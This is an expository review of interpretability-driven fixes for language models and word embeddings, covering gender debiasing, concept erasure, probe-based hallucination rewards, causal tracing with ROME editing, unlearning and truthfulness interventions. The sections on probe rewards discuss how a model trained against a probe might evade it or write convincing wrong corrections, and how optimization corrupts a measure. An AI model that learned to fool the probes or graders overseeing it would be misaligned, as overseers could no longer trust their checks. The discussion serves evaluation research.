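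Bolukbasi and colleagues also described "indirect bias", in which two neutral words are close because both have the same gender association. "Receptionist", for example, was much closer to "softball" than to "football". They measured this bias as the share of the similarity between two words that disappears when the gender direction is removed. For "receptionist" and "softball", it was 67 per cent. This measure, too, is zero by construction once both words are neutralized. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth for indirect bias and offered examples instead. After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations at the softball end of the scale, although "bookkeeper" still was.

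### What Gonen and Goldberg could still recover

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the debiased embedding with measures that do not use the gender direction after the fix. They ran the same tests on GN-GloVe, an embedding by Zhao and colleagues whose training pushes gender information into a single coordinate that users can discard. For both embeddings, they labelled words as male or female by each word's projection onto the gender direction in an embedding without debiasing.

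In one test, they used a standard algorithm to divide the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters without using the labels. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 labelled words and used it to label 4,000 others. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours were male words, and correlated that number with the word's original bias.

| Test | Original embedding | After hard debiasing | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
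|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts the label | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbours correlate with original bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

Guessing would match about half of the labels in the first two tests, so most of the grouping remained after both fixes. Although the labels came from the disputed direction, they were based on its values before debiasing, which the fix could not have altered.

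The percentages probably overstate how much stereotyping remained. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "training camp", so some of the clustering reflects subject matter that a good repair should preserve. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which are both strongly male in the embedding but belong together for other reasons. A further test by Gonen and Goldberg is less open to this objection. After both fixes, female names were still closer to words about family and male names to words about careers, by a margin that would very rarely arise by chance. Gonen and Goldberg did not test whether a program for sorting job applications would pick up these associations, though they argue that it easily could.

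The diagnosis therefore holds only in a weaker form. The direction tracks gender associations, and removing it changes some of them, but some of the bias lies elsewhere. Under the evaluation framework that Barez and colleagues propose, the explanation had a real effect but poor coverage. The score could not reveal the poor coverage because it measured only the bias that the explanation covered.

### Erasing everything that a linear classifier can find

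A natural response is to remove more than one direction and to choose the directions from the data. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) do this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, remove the directions it uses, train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing. After 35 rounds on a GloVe embedding, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words had dropped from 100 to 49.3 per cent. A small neural network, which can combine coordinates non-linearly, still reached 85.0 per cent.

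Repetition is necessary because one round may achieve little. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) explains that removing the direction of a single classifier guarantees only that no other linear classifier is perfect, so the next one may still be quite accurate. Belrose and colleagues replaced the repetition with one calculation in *LEACE* (2023). Their method changes the vectors as little as possible while making their covariance with the label zero, which for two groups means that both have the same average.

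In the four-word example, the group averages are (−0.55, −0.55) and (0.55, 0.55). LEACE would remove the diagonal direction between them. "Nurse" and "engineer" would both move to (−0.05, 0.05), and "receptionist" and "captain" to (0.05, −0.05), so no classifier of any kind could recover the groups.

The guarantee is narrower than the example suggests. If half the female words sit at −1 on a line, half sit at 1, and all the male words sit at 0, both groups average 0 and LEACE has nothing to remove, yet distance from 0 separates them perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that some linear scores can still help rank words by gender when the averages are equal. The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be unreadable across all professions but still readable among nurses alone. A claim that a method has erased gender is incomplete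 unless it specifies the kind of predictor and the population.

Erasure can also test whether a network uses a property that a probe can read. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied INLP to the language model BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. INLP often removes hundreds of directions, which could damage any network, so as a control they also tested removing the same number of random directions. Without erasure, BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent, because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

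| Erased property | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Erasing grammatical relations caused the largest loss of accuracy, slightly more than erasing detailed parts of speech, but removing random directions as a control caused nearly all of that loss too. The case that parts of speech matter is therefore stronger. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, accuracy was 4.67 per cent whether they erased grammatical relations or removed random directions. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information did not reduce the model's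 accuracy.

To check whether INLP had removed only the intended property, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its final step. Accuracy reached 97.3 per cent for broad parts of speech and 92.7 per cent for detailed ones, compared with about 94 per cent originally. It reached only 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so erasing that property had also removed other information.

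### A probe as the training reward

The fix for the word embeddings was a subtraction. Researchers can also train a network to score well on a probe, which makes the probe both the source of the fix and a tempting way to grade it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this to reduce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims that a model states as fact. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model whose weights Google has published. They built on earlier evidence that a model's activations carry information about whether its claims are true, even when its answers do not reflect that information.

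The procedure had four steps:

1. Gemma wrote long answers to about 20,000 factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with access to web search, extracted some 5 million claims and marked 23 per cent of them as unsupported.
2. The researchers trained one probe to locate claims in an answer and another to predict Gemini's verdict from Gemma's activations.
3. Whenever the second probe flagged a claim, they prompted Gemma to maintain, correct or retract it.
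4. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades for such responses, scored the corrections and retractions. These scores, combined with checks that the text was readable and specific, served as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's company article about the same work, says this keeps the model from learning to evade the probes during training.

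On 999 new questions, hallucinations fell by 58 per cent when the trained model ran together with the probes. Only 10 points of this came from the model hallucinating less on its own, with 15.8 unsupported claims per answer instead of 17.5. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without inserted corrections, the model still made about 63 claims per answer, so it had not simply become less informative.

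Two comparisons help show what the probe reward contributed, and training on that reward did better than both. The untrained model, run with the same detection probes and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent, so more than half of the headline figure was available without any training on a probe. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used to train the reward probes brought the reduction to 39.4 per cent in a single run, but left the model's unassisted hallucination rate unchanged.

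This is good evidence that the reward is useful, but weaker evidence for the explanation of why it works. The probes might detect something like Gemma's own doubt about a claim, or they might imitate Gemini's judgement using Gemma's activations as input. Prasad and colleagues compared the probes with Gemma's own written scores. When each method picked the best of 256 responses from the untrained model, the probes' choices resolved 34 per cent of the detected hallucinations and Gemma's scores 22 per cent. But Gemma's scores were also less accurate, so the comparison does not show whether the probes did better because they were more accurate or because they used Gemma's activations. A matched control would train a separate text classifier on the same labels until it was as accurate as the probes, then use it as the reward. If it worked equally well, the result would no longer favour an explanation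 in terms of Gemma's internal beliefs.

The grading was only partly independent. Gemini judged the final answers by searching the web, without access to the probes or Gemma's activations, so the measured improvement was not guaranteed by construction, whereas in hard debiasing it was. But the same Gemini model, with largely the same prompts, had also produced the labels for the probes. If Gemini tends to mark obscure but true claims as unsupported because a search finds nothing, the probes would learn to flag those claims, Gemma would learn to withdraw them, and Gemini would count each withdrawal as a success. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most labels are consistent by construction. They checked more than 500 examples by hand with their own searches but give no rate of agreement, so it is hard to judge how large an error the labels and the grades could share.

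### Whether the probes stayed accurate

The detection probes worked almost as well on the trained model as on the untrained one. They caught about 62 per cent of hallucinations in the untrained model's answers and 61 per cent in the trained model's, where they raised slightly more false alarms. This was the easier test, because training never rewarded the model for a low score on these probes.

For the reward probes, the evidence is less direct. Prasad and colleagues had the probes choose the best of 32 responses from the trained model, once using the frozen copy's activations and once using the trained model's own. Gemini rated the two sets of choices about equally good. Goodfire takes this as a sign that a model can change its behaviour much more easily than it can change its representations to fool a probe. But the reward never depended on the trained model's activations, so altering them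 to fool the probe would not have raised the reward. The result shows that the representations did not drift much, but not what would happen if the probe read the activations of the model being trained.

A model can also get high scores from a frozen probe through its text, by writing convincing corrections that are wrong. The published results are mostly reassuring about this. By Gemini's grading, the share of detected hallucinations that the model resolved with a single response rose from 17 to 52 per cent over training. But the probes became less useful for choosing among responses: using them to pick the best of 32 raised the share from 17 to 31 per cent before training, and only from 52 to 55 per cent afterwards. The trained model's responses may have been too similar for the choice to matter much, or the probes may have become worse at telling good responses from bad. Comparing the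 probes' scores with Gemini's grades on a random sample of responses from several stages of training would help to show which explanation is right.

The detailed results show a side effect. When the detection probe wrongly flagged a true claim, the model kept the claim in about 37 per cent of cases before training and almost never afterwards. The training gave no reward for keeping a claim, and the reward probes were trained only on responses to claims that Gemini considered unsupported. They could grade how well the model withdrew a claim, but they had no examples showing when it should have kept one. The damage was limited because the detector wrongly flagged only about one true claim per answer, and the 58 per cent figure already subtracts this loss. With a less precise detector, the model would withdraw more true claims.

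Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) ran a smaller experiment for a student project at Stanford, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. A linear probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the same probe to the reward. The exact checker revealed the failure, whereas the probe's own score could have been misleading.

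### Two faults in a measure, and what a grader must not share

These cases involve two faults. A measure may cover only part of the problem from the start, as the gender direction did, and as the reward probes did by leaving out true claims. Or it may be accurate at first and become less so because someone optimizes against it. Suppose a probe correctly judges 95 of 100 ordinary answers, and its five errors are false answers in a confident style that it scores highly. Training on the probe will make such answers more common. If they grow to half of all answers, the probe will be wrong about half the time, even though it hasn't changed.

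Poor coverage and damage from optimization need different remedies. Researchers can discover poor coverage before they apply a fix by comparing the measure with another measure of the same problem. Making a probe predict its own labels more accurately does not help if the labels leave something out. Damage from optimization appears only after the fix, so researchers need to test the measure again on outputs from the changed network, and may need to collect new labels or stop training earlier. The same applies to persona vectors, which are directions for character traits that researchers sometimes use during training.

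Hard debiasing had a version of both problems. Before the fix, a word's projection predicted its neighbours fairly well, with a correlation of 0.741. Afterwards the projection was zero for every neutral word, so it carried no information about the associations that remained.

An independent grader should not use the direction or probe behind the diagnosis, or a new probe trained on the same labels. It also should not rely on the same labelling procedure, because an error in that procedure would affect the diagnosis, the fix and the grade. The test cases have to be chosen independently too. In the analogy test, humans judged the analogies, but the gender direction still determined which analogies they saw, so the test was not independent.

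A suitable check for the hallucination probes would have people verify a random sample of claims from both models against original sources, without knowing which model wrote each claim or whether the probes had flagged it. The sample should include true claims that the trained model withdrew. If this is too expensive at scale, an automatic grader can do most of the checking once people have validated it on such a sample. Researchers have done this when grading agents that ask unnecessary questions.

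## Editing facts at the place where they seem to be stored

To test whether a language model stores a fact in a particular layer, researchers can do more than check whether editing that layer changes the fact. If the layer stores the fact, editing it should change the fact more reliably than editing another layer. The facts with the clearest evidence of being stored in that layer should also be the easiest to change there. The best-known claim about where language models store knowledge failed this harder test, and researchers still disagree about what the failure means.

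### Tracing one fact

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its activations for each token form a hidden state, to which every layer makes two contributions: attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information already at that token. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find the states that matter when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, Causal Tracing, is a form of activation patching:

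1. Run the model on the prompt and record every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again after adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" at the input. The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its recorded value. Let the later layers continue from there.
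4. Measure how much of the probability comes back, then repeat for the other tokens and layers.

*indirect effect = P(correct answer, noisy run with one state restored) − P(correct answer, noisy run)*

For a similar prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one. If restoring a state raised the probability to a hypothetical 0.400, the indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43 per cent of the probability that the noise had removed.

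Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt recovered some of this loss, as expected so close to the answer. Surprisingly, restoring a single state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, also recovered up to 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at this site recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

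A restored state includes whatever the earlier layers contributed, so recovery shows that the information is present by that point but not which weights supplied it. To test the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues held their outputs at that token to the values from the noisy run. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that the effect depends on the middle MLPs processing that state. They hypothesised that these MLPs recognise the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

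### Rewriting the fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues tested the hypothesis with an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, *W*, as a memory that turns a key, representing the subject, into a value, representing what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key *k\** by averaging the MLP's internal activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over texts with different openings. It then searches for a value *v\** that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix:

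*new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)*

*C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by *k\** gives exactly *v\**, and the outputs for other keys change in proportion to their overlap with *k\**. If *C* is the identity matrix and *k\** is (1, 0), for example, a subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, but one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60 per cent of the change.

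On 7,500 false facts from a new dataset, CounterFact, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when the prompt was a paraphrase. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it still gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did about as well on the edited prompts, but the true answer remained more probable for the similar subjects only 40.4 per cent of the time.

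Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where the average causal tracing effect was strongest. They concluded that they understood both where the model stores facts and how. Yet they conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one of them is weak evidence of which one held the fact before.

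### Whether a stronger trace predicts a better edit

Tracing and editing results can match on average even if the trace for an individual fact is uninformative. Hase and colleagues therefore compared them fact by fact. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it already completed correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default because the average trace points there. For many facts, however, the trace was strongest well outside the layers that editing methods usually change, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

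They edited each fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and measured three things. The rewrite score is the gain in the probability of the new, false answer as a share of the largest possible gain:

*rewrite score = (probability after edit − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)*

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 would score 0.88 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.90. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is 1 if predictions about similar subjects stay the same and 0 if they change as much as possible.

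At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace at that layer were slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues used regression to predict the scores from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect at that layer, or from both. The table gives R², the share of the variation in scores that each prediction accounts for.

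| Task and method | Score | Layer | Tracing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact, ROME | Rewrite | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Insert a false fact, ROME | Paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Insert a false fact, ROME | Neighbourhood | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Insert a false fact, MEMIT | Rewrite | 0.677 | 0.024 | 0.678 |
| Insert a false fact, fine-tuning one layer | Rewrite | 0.756 | 0.062 | 0.758 |
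| Erase a fact, ROME | Rewrite | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
| Fact Forcing, fine-tuning five layers | Rewrite | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

MEMIT is a successor to ROME that can edit many facts at once and spreads each change over several layers.

The first row is less decisive than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at all the other layers except the last. Hase and colleagues' regression errors imply that the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the average at layer 28, the last layer, must be close to zero. The 0.947 therefore mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. Nearly every edit at the earlier layers succeeded, which left little variation for even a perfect measure of storage to predict.

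In the other rows, layer leaves more variation that tracing could explain. It leaves 72 per cent of the variation in the paraphrase score unexplained, but tracing accounts for only another 2.4 percentage points. With MEMIT and fine-tuning, layer leaves about a quarter to a third of the variation in the rewrite score unexplained, and tracing adds at most 0.2 percentage points. The neighbourhood score is a less useful test, because layer hardly predicts it either and some of its variation may be noise. Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero. The results also held for the 74 facts with traces concentrated in a few layers, so tracing probably did not fail only because most facts are spread over many layers.

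A different explanation is that tracing a single prompt is unreliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for one wording, 12 for another and 20 for a third. Even if the fact had a fixed location, a measurement that shifts this much between paraphrases could not reliably predict which edits would succeed. These are only a few examples, but they count against using a single trace to choose a layer.

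The high rewrite scores are a bigger problem for the original inference that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. If we treat the scores as rough success rates, an edit at layer 6 works 99 per cent of the time when the fact is stored there and at least 96 per cent of the time when it is stored in almost any other layer. A researcher who initially gives a probability of 0.5 to the fact being in layer 6 should therefore raise it only to about 0.51 after a successful edit. Wang and Veitch found the same problem with edits at random attention heads, and it also arises when researchers confine edits to a causal band of layers in an agent.

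### Making the edit resemble the trace

Hase and colleagues considered whether they had chosen the wrong kind of edit, since inserting a new fact might not require changing the old one. They therefore tried four other tasks. Fact Erasure lowers the probability of the true answer, and Fact Amplification raises it. Tracing Reversal trains the model to answer the normal prompt as it did in the noisy run. Fact Forcing adds noise to the subject, as tracing does, and trains the model to give the true answer anyway.

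For ROME and MEMIT, tracing added practically nothing to the prediction of erasure, even though erasing a fact is where knowing its location should help most. The only clear relationship was in Fact Forcing, where tracing raised the explained variation from 63.4 to 66.6 per cent when five layers were fine-tuned. That increase is almost 9 per cent of the variation that the choice of layer left unexplained, comparable to a correlation of about 0.3 within a layer. Always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than following the trace.

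Fact Forcing, the exception, uses the same damaged input and the same target as tracing. Hase and colleagues attribute the relationship to the damaged input, because the tasks with the same target but a normal input did not show it. A trace seems to predict, weakly, where an edit can repair a damaged prompt, but correcting a model's knowledge doesn't require that repair.

More recent work suggests that the match between tracing and editing varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in hidden words instead of writing strictly from left to right. In LLaDA, the strength of the trace and the success of edits had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the trace had weakened. Like Meng and colleagues, the paper compares whole layers,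 so even the 0.98 correlation does not show that tracing a particular fact identifies where to edit it.

### How an edit can override a fact without replacing it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another. This is possible because each layer adds to a running total. Suppose layers 4, 8 and 16 each add 2 points to the score for "Seattle", and no layer adds anything for "Paris". An edit that adds 10 points for "Paris" at layer 6 or layer 12 would change the answer, although all three layers would still add their points for "Seattle". Erasure can work this way too, since subtracting 6 points from "Seattle" at layer 6 would hide the fact without removing it from any of the three layers.

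Hase and colleagues summarise the idea as the claim that many layers could store a fact and some happen to. They find this puzzling because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues had supported their own version with evidence that transformer layers can be swapped with little effect, but Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

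A trace and a successful edit therefore cannot show that a layer stores a fact, which would mean that its weights supplied the original information and that the model would lose the fact without them. Hase and colleagues still accept the weaker diagnosis that middle MLPs take part in recalling facts, and their result does not refute it. But they reject the inference that a successful edit further supports that diagnosis.

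Part of the original evidence still holds. ROME works better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, as expected from the average trace, and Hase and colleagues say this insight came from tracing. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence here too.

### Removing a fact so that it stays removed

An overridden fact should be easier to recover than a deleted one. Researchers who work on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, can therefore use difficulty of recovery as a stricter criterion than the rewrite score. Guo, Syed and colleagues used it in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) to argue that localization can help after all, if it finds the right stage of processing.

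Guo and colleagues divide the recall of a fact into two stages. In fact lookup, early or middle MLPs add a subject's properties to its hidden state. In extraction, later components turn that information into an answer in the required format. They argue that methods such as Causal Tracing, which measure only effects on the output, tend to select extraction components. Removing those components would leave the information available for answers in other formats.

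To find the lookup stage for athletes and their sports, the researchers trained probes on every layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, such as layers 2 to 7 in the language model Gemma-7B. For CounterFact, which has too many possible answers for such a probe, they first identified the components that affect the answer directly, then the MLPs that feed into those components. They fine-tuned only the selected components. The selections made by fact lookup, by tracing and at random all had the same number of parameters.

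In one experiment, the researchers removed the model's knowledge of which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport for these athletes, first when prompted with the wording used for training and then in multiple-choice questions with four options.

| Components changed | Training wording | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
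| Causal Tracing selection | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Attribution patching selection | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Random selection | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Attribution patching is a faster approximation of activation patching. After an edit to the components selected with it, the model never gave the right sport when asked in the training wording but usually did in multiple choice. We would expect this if the edit had disrupted extraction and left the fact in place. That pattern is better evidence for the two-stage account than the success of the fact-lookup edit alone.

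The advantage over simpler methods is much smaller. Training the whole model left 19.6 per cent accuracy, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The random selection is not a fair control in this experiment, because it failed to remove the knowledge even when the questions were worded as in training. But when Guo and colleagues replaced individual athletes' sports or CounterFact facts with false ones, edits to the fact-lookup selection carried over to multiple-choice questions better than edits to any other selection, including random MLPs.

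They also retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63 per cent of the lost knowledge after edits based on Causal Tracing, and only about 20 per cent after fact-lookup edits. But edits to random components or to the whole model resisted retraining nearly as well as the fact-lookup edits. The results are therefore stronger evidence that Causal Tracing identified a poor place to edit than that the lookup layers are an especially good one.

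In a third test, probes could still recover the original sport from early layers almost perfectly after edits based on tracing, but much less accurately after fact-lookup edits. This test is not fully independent, because probes were also used to choose the lookup layers for these facts. The multiple-choice test does not have that problem, but its result could have another explanation. The lookup layers for athletes come early in the network, and a change there may affect every answer format simply because more layers follow it. Editing random MLPs does not rule this out, because they come from all depths. A better control would edit other components at the same depth.

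Guo and colleagues present their work as qualifying the result of Hase and colleagues, but the two groups use different criteria. Hase and colleagues ask whether the strength of a fact's trace predicts how well an edit changes the answer, mostly in the original wording or close to it. Guo and colleagues ask which of several selections makes a change last when the format changes or someone retrains the model. They too found that the selections performed about equally well in their editing tasks in the original wording, but Causal Tracing did poorly by their stricter criterion. Their results support a different localization, but they don't show that facts with stronger evidence for the lookup layers are easier to remove by editing those layers.

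### Models in which the storage place is known

Later evidence on localized unlearning is mixed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a model removed knowledge as effectively as changing the regions a localization method chose. All such comparisons are limited because nobody knows where the knowledge really is, and checking one localization method against another shows only whether they agree.

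Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided the problem by choosing the location themselves. They continued training language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the invented personal details of 1,200 people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only a randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible parameters, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. They then applied existing unlearning methods to three of the groups and checked which parameters had changed.

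Precision here is the probability that a method changed a randomly chosen parameter from the correct set more than one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. Yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as OracleGrad, a simple method that could change only the correct parameters and scored 0.915. This is direct evidence that an unlearning method can suppress knowledge in a model's output while largely missing the parameters that store it.

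The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models briefly on other people's details and prompted them 200 times for each deleted profile. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, followed by SimNPO, while two methods that try to locate the knowledge before deleting it leaked many. OracleGrad and SimNPO were equally good at not leaking phone and driving licence numbers, so correct targeting did not always help. OracleGrad also uses a different training objective from SimNPO, so running it on an equally large random set of parameters would show how much of its advantage comes from the location.

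These results may not carry over to ordinary models, which may store knowledge much less locally. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. With all three methods tested, models that represented the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately lost less of the wanted knowledge. Correctly locating unwanted knowledge may therefore still be a poor guide to repair if the same parameters also hold knowledge worth keeping. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats choosing which parameters to update, and whether to change that choice during unlearning, as a separate decision from the unlearning objective. For sensitive data, Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining memorization to chosen parameters during training, so that anyone who later has to delete the data knows where it is stored.

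## Making a model truthful by editing selected attention heads

Researchers have also tried to localize a language model's tendency to give true answers, which is much broader than a single fact. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. LLaMA-7B did badly on it, but probes on the model's activations could distinguish true answers from false ones with up to 83.3 per cent accuracy. Li and colleagues suspected that the activations often contained information about what was true that the model's answers didn't reflect, and found that this information was easiest to read from a small share of the attention heads.

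The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's is partly to be expected, because judging a given answer is easier than writing one. False answers also outnumber true ones in the benchmark, so a probe that called every answer false would be right about 56 per cent of the time. Still, the diagnosis led to a fix: shifting the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes in the direction associated with true answers while the model writes.

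### How the intervention works

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. For each token, a head gathers information from earlier tokens and outputs 128 numbers. A matrix converts these into 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to the running total that later layers read. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) changes the 128 numbers before the conversion:

1. Run the model on each question followed by one of its true or false answers, and record every head's output at the last token.
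2. Train a separate probe on each head, and select the heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out data.
3. For each selected head, subtract the average output for false answers from the average for true ones. This gives a direction.
4. Add that direction to the head's output at every token while the model writes its answer.

Leaving out the MLP, the edited layer computes:

*new total = old total + sum over all heads of Q(x + ασθ)*

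Here *x* is a head's ordinary output, *Q* is its conversion matrix and *θ* is its direction, scaled to length one. *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and *α* sets the strength of the edit. *θ* is zero for heads outside the selection. With a *σ* of 0.2 and an *α* of 15, the edit would move a selected head's output by 3 units.

Li and colleagues chose 48 heads. Their main score multiplies the answers' truthfulness by their informativeness, because a model that always replied "I have no comment" would never say anything false. The table shows the score for LLaMA-7B at the best strength for each kind of edit.

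| Edit | True × informative |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Selected heads, random directions | 31.2% |
| Selected heads, probe's own direction | 34.8% |
| Selected heads, difference of averages | 42.3% |
| All heads | 35.4% |

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, ITI raised the score from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. It also helped slightly on three other question sets without new tuning. The results for random directions show that the effect isn't due to disturbance alone, and the last row suggests that leaving most heads untouched helps. But neither comparison shows whether a different set of 48 heads would have worked as well.

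### Random heads with the original edit

Wang and Veitch ran that missing control on Alpaca, comparing the 16 heads chosen by the probes with 16 random sets of 16 heads. They computed a direction for every head by the same method and tried a range of strengths. The chosen heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random sets often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. A fix that works while its controls fail is normally good evidence for the diagnosis, so at this point the case for the chosen heads looked stronger than it had in the original work.

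However, the control varied both the location and the quality of the edit, because the same activation statistics were used to select the heads and build the edits. If a probe can't separate true from false answers at some head, the average activations for the two kinds of answer are probably close together, and their difference is mostly noise. Suppose the averages are (0.03, −0.01) and (0.01, 0.02). The difference is (0.02, −0.03), but another sample of questions might reverse it. Scaling this difference to length one produces a full-sized edit in a nearly arbitrary direction. Random directions had hardly helped even at the selected heads, so a poor result at a random head may be due to the edit rather than the head.

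### Random heads with the best available edit

To remove this difference, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit at each location. They used preference training, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same question. Here the better answer was true and the worse one false. The training tracks how far the edit has shifted the model towards the true answer:

*margin = log(new ÷ old probability of the true answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of the false answer)*

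If the true answer becomes twice as likely and the false one half as likely, the margin is log 4, or about 1.4. Training moves the margin towards a fixed target, and Wang and Veitch tried targets between 1 and 5. The target keeps the edit from changing the model without limit.

The edit has nearly the same form as in ITI. A vector *b*, learned for each chosen head, replaces *σθ*, and a number that depends on the layer's current activations replaces the fixed strength *α*. For every other head, *b* is zero.

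When Wang and Veitch optimized the edit across all 1,024 heads, the model became almost perfectly truthful while remaining informative. This undermines one piece of the earlier evidence, because editing all heads had seemed worse than editing a few only because the edit was crude. Optimizing the edit at just the 16 chosen heads worked about as well. Without a control, this would look like very strong support for the localization.

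But the same random sets that had failed with the original edit often did equally well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five were each enough on their own to match training across all heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would do the same. So even if a single head did govern truthfulness, a successful edit would only narrow the search to about 200 candidates.

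The other 19 heads did not match full training, so location does seem to matter, but the probes did not measure the difference it makes. Wang and Veitch also give no statistical test for their second comparison, and "often as good" is consistent with a modest average advantage for the chosen heads.

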